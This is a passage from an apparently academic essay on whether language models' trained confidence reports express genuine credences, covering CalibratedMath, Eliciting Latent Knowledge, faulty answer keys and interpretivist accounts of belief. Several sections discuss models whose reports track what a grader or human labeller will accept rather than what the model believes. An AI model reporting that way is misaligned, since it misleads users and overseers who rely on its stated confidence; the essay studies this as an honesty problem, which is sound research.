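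They concede that human raters reward what they believe to be true, which may be false. Scoring confidence against checked answers ties reports more closely to the truth, because a report scores best when it is near 1 for a right answer and near 0 for a wrong one. By their standard, the states behind such a report should be at least as good candidates for credences as the states that human ratings shape. But designers also make thermometers to be accurate, and thermometers have no beliefs. The argument removes an obstacle to ascribing credences to fine-tuned models without proving that the models have them.

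Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to measure a model's credence. They ask the model whether a proposition is true, add up the probabilities it gives to all the ways of saying yes, and divide by the total for all the ways of saying yes or no. Suppose a model gives a combined probability of 56% to affirmative answers about Fincher, 14% to negative ones and 30% to evasions. Its credence is 0.56/(0.56 + 0.14) = 80%. The measure captures only what a model reveals in its answers, so they accept that it would fail for a model that can lie.

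They argue that fine-tuning for truthfulness also means these credences should obey the laws of probability. Their argument, which comes from the philosopher James Joyce, uses the Brier score. If a model has a credence of 60% in a claim and 60% in its negation, its total Brier loss is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, whichever is true. With 50% in each, the loss is always 0.50. A model that aims at the truth should therefore avoid the first pair of credences. This requirement doesn't apply to a model trained only to predict inconsistent text.

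This account gives the credence view only limited support. Hofweber and colleagues exclude phrases like "I am quite sure" from the answers they count, to keep a model's credence separate from its comments on its own confidence. They think the two should match and that a mismatch is arguably a kind of incoherence, but whether they match in real models is an empirical question. If the model in the example reported 70% confidence in its answer, its report would differ from its credence by 10 percentage points.

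They also doubt that conditionalisation is yet a norm for language models, which makes their position hard to combine with Greaves and Wallace's theorem. They find it unclear what a model's evidence would be, and they regard fine-tuning as a change that someone imposes on a model rather than the model's rational response. The first doubt seems too strong for information in a prompt. They count what people learn from each other in conversation as evidence, and a model that reads a document before answering is in a similar position. The second doubt is more serious for confidence training, in which an algorithm changes the model's parameters.

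### The CalibratedMath experiment

Lin and colleagues argued in 2022 that a model could learn to express uncertainty it already had. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on CalibratedMath, a set of 21 kinds of arithmetic task. They left GPT-3's answers unchanged and trained it to state its confidence in them.

Lin and colleagues did not use a proper scoring rule for these reports. The target for each answer was GPT-3's accuracy on questions of that type. They acknowledged that 10 × 10 = 100 might therefore get a low target, because most two-digit multiplications were hard for GPT-3. They considered reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule more principled, but supervised training was easier to run on OpenAI's system. They explained to a reader online that training written confidence directly on whether each answer was right would have required reinforcement learning.

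Targets of this kind penalise a model for distinguishing between questions of the same type. Suppose GPT-3 gets one of two such questions right and reports 100% for the right answer and 0% for the wrong one. Its Brier loss is 0, but training pushes both reports towards 50%, which would raise the loss to 0.25. Lin and colleagues saw signs of this conflict during training, when the Brier loss stopped improving even though the reports kept getting closer to their targets. They therefore stopped training after about 2,700 examples.

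GPT-3 could be well calibrated on the training tasks just by learning its success rate on each type of question, so transfer to new types is better evidence of a credence. The training set covered tasks such as addition, subtraction and rounding. One test set, Multiply-divide, covered tasks such as multiplication, division and remainders. The other, Multi-answer, had questions with many right answers, such as naming a prime below 208. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training tasks but 65% on Multi-answer, so to be well calibrated there, it had to report higher confidence on questions unlike those it had trained on.

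The table gives the Brier loss for each source of confidence, where lower is better:

| Source of confidence | Multi-answer | Multiply-divide |
|---|---|---|
| Written report, as a number | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Written report, as one of five words | 0.290 | 0.127 |
| Answer probability | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Trained probability of "True" | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Surface features of the question | 0.297 | 0.177 |
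| Accuracy on the training set, every time | 0.341 | 0.153 |

On Multi-answer, the numerical reports did much better than any other source and beat the best constant report, whose loss, calculated from the last row, would be about 0.244. On Multiply-divide, the numerical reports did slightly worse than the best constant report, whose loss would be about 0.146, while answer probability did far better.

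The "True" row comes from a version of GPT-3 that Lin and colleagues trained to judge whether GPT-3's answers were correct. Its training loss was the logarithmic score, so it is the only source of confidence in the table that they trained on individual outcomes with a proper scoring rule. It did well on Multiply-divide but was very underconfident on Multi-answer.

Lin and colleagues used these comparisons to rule out two simple explanations of the written reports. The reports were not just restatements of answer probability, because they did much better on Multi-answer, and the losses of the two were only moderately correlated across question types in Multiply-divide. The reports were also not based only on surface cues, because a regression that used the number of digits, the operation and the number format had a higher loss on both test sets. On Multi-answer, however, the regression's loss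 was only 0.007 higher than that of the word reports.

They also found that 50 examples in the prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning. That seemed too few to teach the model new features that would carry over to other tasks, so they inferred that GPT-3 already had features related to correctness. A probe gave further evidence of such features. They concluded that GPT-3 was learning to communicate its own uncertainty, which they called honesty.

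The evidence that the model used existing features is better than the evidence that its reports were honest. A model with a degree of belief about each answer would have such features, but so would a model with only a rough sense of which problems it finds hard. Transfer was also uneven. When Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on Multiply-divide instead, its numerical reports had a loss of 0.363 on Multi-answer, well above that of the best constant. Confidence levels above 50% were rare in that training set, and GPT-3 seemed to write only numbers it had seen in training. If so, it could not have reported a credence of 96% without having seen "96%" in training.

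### Gradient descent does the maximising

Savage's respondent chooses a report by calculating her expected score from her own credences. In confidence training, gradient descent shapes the reports according to how often answers are right. A network can learn to produce high-scoring reports without representing the score or choosing anything.

The difference would be extreme for Savage's "perfect fool", an expert who always gives a very small probability to what actually happens and to nothing else. The fool is as useful as someone who knows everything, because you can reverse his opinions, but you would not adopt them as your own. Suppose a model has a credence of 5% in each of its right answers and 95% in each of its wrong ones. If it maximised its own expected score, it would report those credences. Training that let the report depend on the credence would push the reports towards 100%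 for the right answers and 0% for the wrong ones. The reports would then depend causally on the model's credences but be nearly the opposite of them.

Savage thought an "ideally intelligent Robinson Crusoe" could manage with any strictly proper scoring rule and no instruction, but he doubted that ordinary people would respond well without coaching, and he saw no point in withholding it. Gradient descent requires even less understanding of the rule than Crusoe has, because it changes the network's reports whether or not the network represents the rule.

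His argument would still apply to a model that had learned to pursue a high score and work out which reports would get one. But such a model would report its probability that the grader will mark the answer correct. If it were nearly certain that Fincher directed the film but thought the answer key had an even chance of naming someone else, its best report would be about 50%. The report would express a credence about the marking, which matches its credence about the film only if the model trusts the key.

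### Networks may not use all their evidence

Greaves and Wallace's agent has a single set of credences based on everything she learns, but a network might use some information for its report and other information for its answers. In the CalibratedMath experiment, GPT-3's answer probability before any confidence training predicted its correctness on Multiply-divide better than the confidence numbers it later learned to write. Training those numbers on a proper scoring rule might have narrowed the gap, since the targets Lin and colleagues used didn't train the model to distinguish between questions of the same type.

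Training with a proper scoring rule can also make a model's report differ from its credence. In the worked example, the best report for strongly recalled answers on obscure topics was 75%, although the model's credence in them was 95%. Since the score depends only on the report, training towards 75% does not directly train the model's yes-or-no answers, and on Hofweber and colleagues' definition the credence could stay at 95%. A rational agent would revise both together, and a network might too if both came from the same internal state, but the theorem does not guarantee that they do.

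The theorem still shows that a report can be both a credence and the best estimate of how often such answers are right, as it would be for a rational agent with accurate expectations. The functional argument does not depend on who maximises the score, but it requires the state behind the report to affect more than the report. Neither objection defeats Hofweber and colleagues' case for credences in fine-tuned models, either. But they measure those credences by yes-or-no answers, so anyone who uses their account to defend the view still has to show that the model's confidence reports agree with those answers.

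## The view that an optimal report only estimates correctness

An opposing view is that training with a proper scoring rule only produces a number for deciding how far to trust an answer, and that a good score gives no reason to think the number is also the model's degree of belief.

### Measuring a credence and eliciting a probability

Keeling and Street distinguish measuring a credence from eliciting a probability by what counts as success. A measurement succeeds if the number matches a degree of belief the model has, while an elicited probability succeeds if it has some useful property, such as calibration. Engineers can train the model to give probabilities with that property, and they can check calibration with an answer key, but to check a measurement they need evidence about the credence itself.

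Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to language models generally mean it literally. These researchers offer experimental evidence for their attributions, which suggests that they think there is a fact to discover. Keeling and Street also argue that "confidence" isn't just shorthand for the probability of the next token, because researchers attribute confidence in claims about films and logical inferences, not only in claims about which word comes next. Much of the research aims at honesty, which Keeling and Street take as evidence that researchers mean more than an elicited probability. Besides Lin and colleagues, Keeling and Street cite Amanda Askell and colleagues, who wrote in 2021 that imitating a humble and honest expert is not enough.

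More recent papers also use the language of belief. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a model's confidence function as its credence that an answer is correct. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) treats token probabilities, consistency across samples and written reports as three ways to estimate a model's belief.

But researchers can try to measure a credence and get only a probability. Training the model in the worked example to give the best-scoring reports would make it more useful to users but less honest about its own state.

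### Whether there is a credence to measure

Keeling and Street's second claim is that language models plausibly have credences in the mentalist sense, but that nobody has shown that they do. They give little weight to a model's statements that it has credences, since a model trained to mimic human language might make such statements even if it had none.

They see more promise in arguing that credences best explain what models can do. Some models can move through a simulated environment with commands like "move left" and then describe its layout. Degrees of confidence about the layout would explain this ability, but so might statistical patterns in language. Successful probes do not settle the question either, because a credence must pair a proposition with a degree of confidence.

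Newer evidence makes it more plausible that models have belief-like states. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) found that steering a model's activations along directions identified by probes reliably changed its later behaviour. The representations were only moderately coherent, but Mendozza and Søgaard argue that the results fit some standard philosophical accounts of belief. Even if they are right, a model's confidence report might depend on some other state.

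### Doubts about the measures

Keeling and Street's third claim is that current methods may not track a model's credences even if it has them. They first argue that a written report cannot directly indicate a credence. A model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities, so a report of 75% is one of several that the model might have given.

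Researchers can instead ask the same question many times. If a model's most common answer is 95% and nearly all its answers fall between 93% and 97%, Keeling and Street find it plausible to infer a credence of about 95%. But the distribution of answers also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours more likely tokens. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model reports 95% four times in five and 60% otherwise, for an average of 88%. With the same parameters, the average rises to 93% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 83% at temperature 2. Some sampling methods also exclude less likely tokens, which makes a model look more consistent.

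Keeling and Street accept that researchers can avoid these distortions by sampling at the temperature used in training, typically 1, and excluding no tokens. Their remaining objection is that nobody has identified a mechanism that would make a credence show up reliably in the distribution of answers.

Token probabilities raise a different problem, because they apply to words while credences apply to propositions. Hofweber and colleagues avoid relying on a single word by counting all the ways of saying yes or no. But Keeling and Street reject this kind of measure too, because it ignores words like "probably" and "unsure", which also express attitudes to the claim. If a model gives 70% to "yes" and 12% to "probably", there is no obvious way to combine them into one credence. The probabilities can also change when a researcher asks "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" instead of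 "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?"

### What randomness shows

The argument about written reports shows that a single report can miss the credence, but it doesn't show that the report is uninformative. A thermometer whose readings vary by a degree still measures temperature, and averaging several readings gives a more accurate result. People's judgements also vary, and *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites psychological research in which the average of two estimates from the same person was more accurate than a single estimate.

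The randomness in models' reports is often modest. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence in the same answer repeatedly. The standard deviation of Claude's ratings averaged 0.021 on one set of difficult questions and 0.127 on another, the highest of six combinations of model and question set. Averaging 25 independent reports would reduce even the higher figure to about 0.025.

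Even one report can reveal a lot about a model's other answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat each report as a random draw around a hidden degree of belief, which they infer from a model's responses to many prompts about the same case. In the best models they tested, a single report gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other responses together. They tested existing models without training them with a scoring rule.

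Averaging does not remove errors that every sample shares. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, kept a model's answers to 99 trivia questions fixed and changed only how they asked for its confidence. For DeepSeek Flash, paraphrasing the prompt changed the reported probability by 0.084 on average. Drawing more samples from one prompt would not reveal such a shift.

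Different methods of measuring confidence can also disagree. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that written reports, agreement between samples and internal probes did not behave like interchangeable measures of one quantity. This supports Keeling and Street's third claim better than randomness does, because it leaves open which method, if any, measures a credence.

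Li and colleagues proved that the optimal report under their loss is deterministic. But a model that reports 70% every time could be stating either its credence or its success rate on the topic, so the argument for this view has to be based on what the training rewards.

### Equal behaviour earns equal scores

The score depends only on the report and the outcome. For a question x, let P(y, q given x) be the probability that a network gives answer y with report q, and let S(q, a(x, y)) be the score of that report given the answer's outcome. The network's expected score on the question is

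Σ P(y, q given x) × S(q, a(x, y)),

where the sum runs over all answers and reports. The network affects this sum only through the probabilities of its outputs. Two networks with the same output probabilities for every question therefore get the same expected score, whatever states lie behind their reports.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, constructed two small networks, one with feedback connections and one that passes its signal along a chain. If an experimenter sets the input and reads the output after a fixed delay, each output is equally likely from either network, so no number of these trials can distinguish them. If the experimenter also records one internal unit, about 17 trials give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network.

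Ordinary training can also produce different mechanisms for similar behaviour. He et al. compared training runs of a language model that differed only in random seed. Two runs reached 99% and 97% accuracy on the same task, but one used a single attention head (a component that moves information between words) to carry the answer, and the other used five.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a similar problem in training a model to report what it knows. In its example, a security system predicts what a camera will show, and a "reporter" answers questions about whether a diamond is safe. One possible reporter answers from the system's understanding of the situation. Another predicts what a person watching the video would say. If people label every training example correctly, both reporters have the same loss, and it is not obvious which one gradient descent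 would find. A network that reports its credence and one that estimates its success rate could be just as hard to distinguish by their scores.

A good score therefore does not show that a report expresses the model's credence. If two hypotheses about a network predict the same reports, seeing those reports should not change anyone's odds between them.

This is a problem for behaviourists too, because the training tests only a small part of a model's behaviour. Two models might both answer "David Fincher" and report 70%, even though one would pay at most 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if Fincher directed the film and the other would pay 95 cents. They would get the same score, because neither is offered the ticket during training.

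Even if an optimal report only estimates correctness, a trained network may still have a credence and use it in its report. Similarly, some pupils understand a subject even though a written exam may be unable to distinguish them from pupils who have memorised the answers. Training may also favour using the credence. If a network already has one that separates its right answers from its wrong ones, basing the report on it may be easier than learning a separate estimate. If the credence also reflects information about correctness that the report could not get in any other way, a report that ignored it would score worse. One way to look for such information is to test whether an outside predictor can match the model's reports.

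### The grader's verdict

In the training that Damani and colleagues and Fan and colleagues describe, a program grades the model's answer by comparing it with a reference answer. The scoring rule scores the confidence report against that grade, so the optimal report is the probability that the program will accept the answer. This holds even if the model is not pursuing a high score and has no belief that a grader exists, because gradient descent adjusts the reports to fit the grades.

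Meyer and colleagues found a faulty answer key in TriviaQA, a widely used set of trivia questions. It listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, who won eight. Suppose a model has a well-calibrated credence of 95% in "eight", and the keys for questions like this reject 20% of right answers and accept no wrong ones. The best-scoring report is then 0.95 × 0.8 = 76%. If the model could tell that this key listed ten, the best report for "eight" would be 0%, however sure it was that Connors had won eight.

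More generally, suppose that an answer has probability c of being true, and that the grader rejects true answers at rate α and accepts false ones at rate β. The best report is

c(1 − α) + (1 − c)β.

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, an answer that is certainly true should get a report of 90%, and one that is certainly false should get 5%.

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) shows wrong labels having this kind of effect on a small classifier trained with the logarithmic score. With correct labels, the classifier's average confidence was 6.6 percentage points above its accuracy. With 20% of the labels wrong, it was 12.3 points below, and with 40% wrong, 24.3 points below. Each result with wrong labels comes from a single run. The training loss may also explain only part of the drop, because a later step that rescaled the classifier's confidence used wrong labels too.

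Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show how to correct a score for a grader's mistakes. If the grader's error rates α and β are known and do not add up to 1, the corrected score's average against the verdicts equals the average of a proper score against the truth. But a correction based on overall error rates can fail when some kinds of question have worse answer keys than others. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) points out that when a key omits some right answers, a grader counts them as errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that mistakes in one set of questions reappear in later sets built from it. A network could learn to recognise questions with faulty keys and lower its reports on them.

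Faulty grading can also lead training to favour one mechanism over another. Christiano and colleagues note that if human labellers make mistakes, training favours a reporter that copies those mistakes over one that translates the system's knowledge. Similarly, a network that predicts the grader's errors will outscore an otherwise identical one that reports an accurate credence about the facts.

The effect may be small when the answer key is good. Meyer and colleagues checked the DeepSeek Flash answers that the key had rejected and judged that four of them were right, which brought the model's total to 90 right answers out of 99. They did not look for wrong answers that the key had accepted. If a key rejects four of every 90 right answers, the best report for an answer that is certainly right would be about 96% on average.

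### Forecasters also learn from feedback

Human forecasters also use feedback to correct their first impressions. A weather forecaster might notice that it rains on only 80% of the days when she feels 90% sure of rain, and learn to say 80% on such days. We would normally call the 80% her belief, even though she reached it by studying her own record. So a model's report could still express its credence even if training adjusted the report to match how often the model is right.

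It is also no objection that a model works out its confidence only after answering, since people may do the same. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) describes theories on which people construct their confidence after making a choice, partly from cues such as how easily the answer came to them, rather than reading it directly from the evidence behind the choice.

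A defender of this view can answer that we call the forecaster's 80% her belief because she had beliefs about the weather before she received any feedback, and the feedback changes how she plans and bets as well as what she says. By contrast, a doctor might read a 30% risk of heart disease off a chart but remain convinced that the patient is healthy and order no tests. The 30% may be an excellent estimate, learned from thousands of earlier patients, but it isn't what the doctor believes.

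Training with a proper scoring rule could leave a model in the doctor's position, because it does not directly train the model's other outputs. But the defender cannot give this answer for a model whose other outputs do change along with its reports. Such a model would be more like the forecaster, and we would have as much reason to call its 70% a belief as to call her 80% one.

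## The view that there is no sharp line between the two

On a third view of confidence reports, a language model can report a probability without there being a definite answer to whether it believes it. Suppose the doctor who reads a 30% risk of heart disease off a chart orders a cheap blood test but not an expensive scan, and tells the patient not to worry. He is acting partly on the chart and partly on his own impression of the patient, and it would be odd to insist that he must either believe the 30% or not believe it. Once we have described everything he says and does, and would say and do in other circumstances, there may be nothing left to find out about whether he believes it.

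A modest version of this view is only that a report can track a credence more or less closely. A stronger version is that "the model's credence" may also not refer to any single quantity. Two people could then know everything about how a network computes and behaves, and still disagree about its credence without either being wrong.

### Beliefs as patterns

The stronger version draws on interpretivism, which holds that a system has beliefs if ascribing beliefs to it is a good way to explain and predict what it does. Dispositionalism, a closely related view, identifies a credence with a set of dispositions to say, infer or choose certain things. A single disposition is rarely enough to determine a credence. For example, someone who refuses all bets on principle can still be more confident of rain than of snow.

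Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explains the idea with a 900-dot picture of five black bars partly obscured by random noise. One could describe the picture dot by dot, or say "five bars" and list the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list of dots, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Ascribing beliefs to people works similarly, because it predicts much of what they do without describing their brains and treats failed predictions as noise.

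Two interpreters can disagree about which parts are noise. In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones ascribe different beliefs to Ella. Their predictions mostly agree, and when they differ, each is sometimes right. If neither can find a pattern in the failures that would improve his account, Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs.

Brown and Jones could disagree about a language model in the same way. Brown ascribes to it a 70% credence that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, because it reports 70% and adds "probably" when it writes about the film. Jones ascribes 95%, because the model would pay 95 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if Fincher directed the film, and never looks the film up when it has the chance. Each has to dismiss some of the model's behaviour as noise.

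Dennett contrasts his position with that of the philosopher Donald Davidson, who compared rival interpretations to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. The two scales give different numbers for the same temperature, but they rank any two days in the same order from colder to hotter. Brown and Jones disagree about what the model will do next, so translating one interpretation into the other's terms will not reconcile them.

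A language model's behaviour may not have enough of a pattern to support either interpretation. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence of representation, for example in Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers used probes on its activations to classify each square as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%, and when they edited those activations, the network's predicted moves changed to match.

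The evidence about action is weaker. Goldstein and Levinstein find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive, because it is unclear whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals. They also raise, but do not explore, the possibility that models differ so much from familiar minds that there is no determinate fact about how our concepts apply to them.

### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

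Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, develop the modest version of the view in more detail. They propose four conditions for a representation inside a model to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to a degree, and the better it meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as a belief. They leave open whether any representation in a language model meets them well enough.

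Accuracy is the condition that training with a proper scoring rule rewards directly. Herrmann and Levinstein require a model's credences to score well on a strictly proper rule, but only on questions where one would expect it to have true beliefs. They compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one starts by assuming that she is right about whether it is raining, without assuming the same about monetary policy.

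They argue that accuracy alone is not enough, because other properties coincide with truth on any set of well-settled claims. For instance, most true sentences in such a set are also easy to verify online. In earlier experiments, they tested probes that other researchers had trained to recognise true sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". The probes were above 80% accurate on common facts but between 40% and 60% accurate on sentences containing "not", even after training on other negated sentences. They had learned a property that coincided with truth in the original sentences but was not truth itself.

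Coherence requires credences to obey the laws of probability, at least roughly, and to stay the same when a claim is rephrased. Calibrated reports can be incoherent. Suppose a model correctly answers 70% of open questions about films and 90% of yes-or-no questions about them, and reports those rates as its confidence. Its reports are calibrated for both types of question. But it gives the proposition that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* a probability of 70% when a user asks who directed the film, and 90% when the user asks whether Fincher did.

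The Brier score favours coherence here, as in James Joyce's argument about a claim and its negation. But training can produce coherence only if the training set includes both kinds of question and the network can recognise that they are equivalent. Researchers can test for coherence even when they don't know the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's credences that it is even and that it is odd should add up to 100%.

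Uniformity requires the same representation, read in the same way, to work across subjects. A network could base its confidence on how strongly it recalls a film when asked about films, and on the number of digits when asked to do a sum, and the score would not penalise it for using two methods. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity in the models studied so far. Marks and Tegmark looked for directions in activation space that separate true from false sentences, and the direction for statements about cities seemed to differ from the direction for negated statements of the same kind.

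Herrmann and Levinstein want uniformity for practical reasons, since researchers need to read beliefs in areas where they do not already know the answers. They accept that what counts as a uniform representation depends on the methods available. They are asking when it is useful to ascribe beliefs to a model, and that can reasonably depend on what researchers can measure. A mentalist will find this dependence strange, because inventing a better probe should not make a network's existing states any more like beliefs.

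The last condition, use, requires the model to rely on the representation as it would on a belief when producing its output. One test is to edit the representation so that it marks a true claim as false, then see whether the model's answers get worse. Training on the score does not directly reward this use of the representation.

One state can also do better than another on some of the four conditions but worse on others. In the worked example, the report based on both topic and recall was the most accurate. But if the model's less accurate credence guided its choices, that credence would do better on use. Herrmann and Levinstein give no formula for weighing accuracy against use, so their account does not always determine which of two states is more like a belief.

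### Which quantity would be the credence?

To check whether a report equals a model's credence, researchers have to choose something to compare it with. At least four quantities are plausible candidates: the probability the model gives to its answer, how often it repeats the answer when sampled again, a probe's estimate that the answer is correct, and whatever explains the model's choices. Here are invented values for two answers, to the questions of who directed *Fight Club* and what the capital of Australia is:

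| Candidate for the credence | David Fincher | Canberra |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 95% | 90% |
| Agreement among ten samples | 70% | 90% |
| Probe's estimate | 60% | 80% |
| Most it would pay for a one-dollar ticket | 85 cents | 75 cents |
| **Confidence report** | **70%** | **85%** |

The report, agreement and the probe's estimate are higher for Canberra, while answer probability and the ticket price are higher for Fincher. Whether the report rises and falls with the credence therefore depends on which quantity is the credence. Rescaling cannot remove the disagreement, because the candidates for the credence rank the two answers differently.

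Real measures disagree in a similar way. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) followed several measures through the same conversations. A simulated user asked a model a short factual question, then asked again, agreed with the answer, or challenged it with a right or wrong alternative. The most detailed results come from Qwen2.5-7B, which Tran did not train with a scoring rule.

The model's written confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when its accuracy stayed the same or rose. Its answer probability often rose at the same points. Tran also asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". That probability hardly changed unless the user proposed a wrong answer, but it dropped by 0.85 on average when the model gave up a right answer for the user's wrong one.

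The fourth measure was a probe that Tran trained to predict whether the model's first answers were correct and then left unchanged. When the user simply asked again and the model gave a second wrong answer, the probe's estimate rose on 79 of 80 questions. It also rose when the user's correction led the model to the right answer. Tran therefore interprets the estimate as a sign of how firmly the model keeps its answer, not of whether the answer is true. On new questions, the pattern held for Qwen2.5-7B but not for four other models. Results from Llama-3-8B gave it some support.

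Kumaran found a related difference between two of the candidates, option probabilities and written confidence. The four models tested answer without reasoning first and, again, had no confidence training. After a correction for overconfidence, the probabilities they gave to multiple-choice options separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for their written confidence. The written confidence was better at predicting whether the models would later stand by an answer than whether the answer was correct.

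Tran concludes that measures which respond to different interventions cannot all be estimates of one underlying confidence. That doesn't follow. Four thermometers can give different readings because one is in the sun and another is broken, even though there is a definite temperature. A mentalist can say that Qwen2.5-7B has a definite credence throughout the conversation and that some of the four measures are bad ones. For example, long conversations may make the model write lower numbers regardless of what it believes.

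But physicists have a theory of temperature that explains why the thermometer in the sun reads too high. No comparable theory identifies which of a network's quantities is its credence. An interpretivist would choose the one that best predicts the model's behaviour across many situations, including its bets, inferences and answers to rephrased questions. If answer probability predicted nearly all of these and the probe's estimate predicted few, answer probability would be the better candidate. If each candidate predicted some of them well and no combination did clearly better, the interpretivist would say that the question of which one is the credence has no answer.

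Dennett allows that in many cases one interpretation will eventually prove better because it extends better to new cases. He claims only that this need not always happen. So disagreement among today's measures is evidence for indeterminacy, but further research on the same network could overturn that conclusion.

Training with a proper scoring rule complicates the comparison further. If answer probability, agreement and the probe's estimate each contain some information about correctness that the others lack, the best-scoring report that can use all three will depend on all of them and generally equal none. A defender of the credence view could call this combination the model's credence, since it takes the most evidence into account. But an interpretivist has little reason to agree if the model's bets still follow answer probability alone.

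### Faithful calibration

Some researchers avoid the question by choosing one candidate as the standard. In work on *faithful calibration*, they test whether the confidence a model expresses matches its intrinsic confidence, which they usually estimate from agreement among samples. They are comparing expressed confidence with a property of the model, not with the correctness of its answers.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, applied this standard to hedging phrases such as "I think" and "it is likely that". They sampled further responses to the same question, and a second model judged which of them contradicted the original sentence. If two in ten did, the intrinsic confidence was 80%. They averaged this figure over all the sentences in which a model used a given phrase to find what the phrase meant for that model.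 A model that wrote "perhaps" only when its samples nearly all agreed would be using the word oddly, but would still pass the test if it did so consistently.

Across 13 models and 11 sets of questions, the phrases had fairly stable meanings within a set. A phrase's average in one part of a set predicted the intrinsic confidence of sentences in another part with average errors of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. Between different sets, the errors rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. Most models seemed to rank the phrases consistently across sets, but much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan excluded sentences without a hedge, the average rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

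Liu and Cohan conclude that models do not express their internal confidence faithfully, even when their words are interpreted on the models' own terms. This follows if internal confidence is agreement among samples. If a probe's estimate or the model's choices could equally count as internal confidence, the results show only that hedges do not track agreement consistently. The same hedges might track one of those other measures better. The study also covers only ordinary verbal hedging, so it does not establish how numerical reports would behave after training with a proper scoring rule.

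Faithful calibration and a proper scoring rule can require opposite reports. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" all ten times it is asked for the capital of Australia. Because its answers all agree, a faithful report would be 100%. But if the model can detect from its activations that it tends to repeat a common mistake on this kind of question, the best-scoring report could be close to 0%.

### Training Gemma to state its own consistency

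In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to train Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, to state in one attempt the confidence that researchers normally estimate by sampling a model many times. Cacioli pre-registered the experiment, publishing the method and the criteria for success before collecting the results.

Before training, Gemma gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers on a test set of 1,000 trivia questions, and its reports had an AUROC of only 0.554. The best of six probes on its activations reached 0.837, so the activations held much more information than the reports. To create training targets, Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 other questions and counted how many were correct. The target was 5% if none were correct, 95% if all ten were, and in between for other counts. He then fine-tuned Gemma to write its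 most common answer followed by the target, without using a proper scoring rule.

The pre-registered plan kept only the questions on which Gemma's most common answer was correct, so that training would not teach it wrong answers. This left 1,107 questions, and nearly all the targets were high. Gemma learned to report high confidence almost every time. AUROC fell to 0.509, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the experiment failed under the pre-registered criteria.

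Cacioli then trained Gemma on all 2,000 questions, including the 893 on which its most common answer was wrong. This change was not in the original plan, so he treats the result as exploratory. AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.501 for a control version trained with the same targets in random order. Accuracy again fell by about 7.5 percentage points. The new skill transferred weakly to multiple-choice questions from a different test, where AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

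Gemma now gave nearly all its answers a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it gave 5% and on 77.1% of those it gave 95%. Reporting those two percentages instead would reduce its average Brier loss from about 0.21 to 0.17 without changing how the answers rank by confidence. Training with a proper scoring rule would push the reports toward those percentages.

The targets measure Gemma's success rate on each question, which Cacioli could not have calculated without an answer key. Despite the paper's title, they do not measure how far Gemma agrees with itself. Gemma got 729 of the 2,000 training questions wrong all ten times. If it gave the same wrong answer to one of these every time, its agreement would be perfect, but the target would be 5%. The key also explains why the ten-sample count had an AUROC of 0.999 on the test questions, which he treats as the ceiling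 for the trained reports.

The experiment still shows that training can make reports follow a chosen quantity much more closely. On the modest version of the view, Gemma's reports came to track its success rate to a moderate degree. They may also have come to track its agreement, if its wrong answers varied more than its right ones, but Cacioli did not measure this separately. Training on a different target could have made the reports follow agreement instead, and neither target would have shown which quantity was Gemma's credence.

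### Clear cases

The most serious objection to the view is that a blurred boundary still has clear cases on either side. There may be no exact height at which a person becomes tall, but someone two metres tall is tall. Similarly, some reports clearly fail to track a credence.

The topic-based report from the worked example was 70% for every answer on a familiar topic, whatever the model's credence. Suppose the model's answer probability, its agreement among samples, the probe's estimate and its ticket prices all rise with recall and do not otherwise depend on the topic. Then the report neither equals nor correlates with any of them, and changing one of them while holding the topic fixed would not change the report. This report would therefore not track credence, however the term was made precise.

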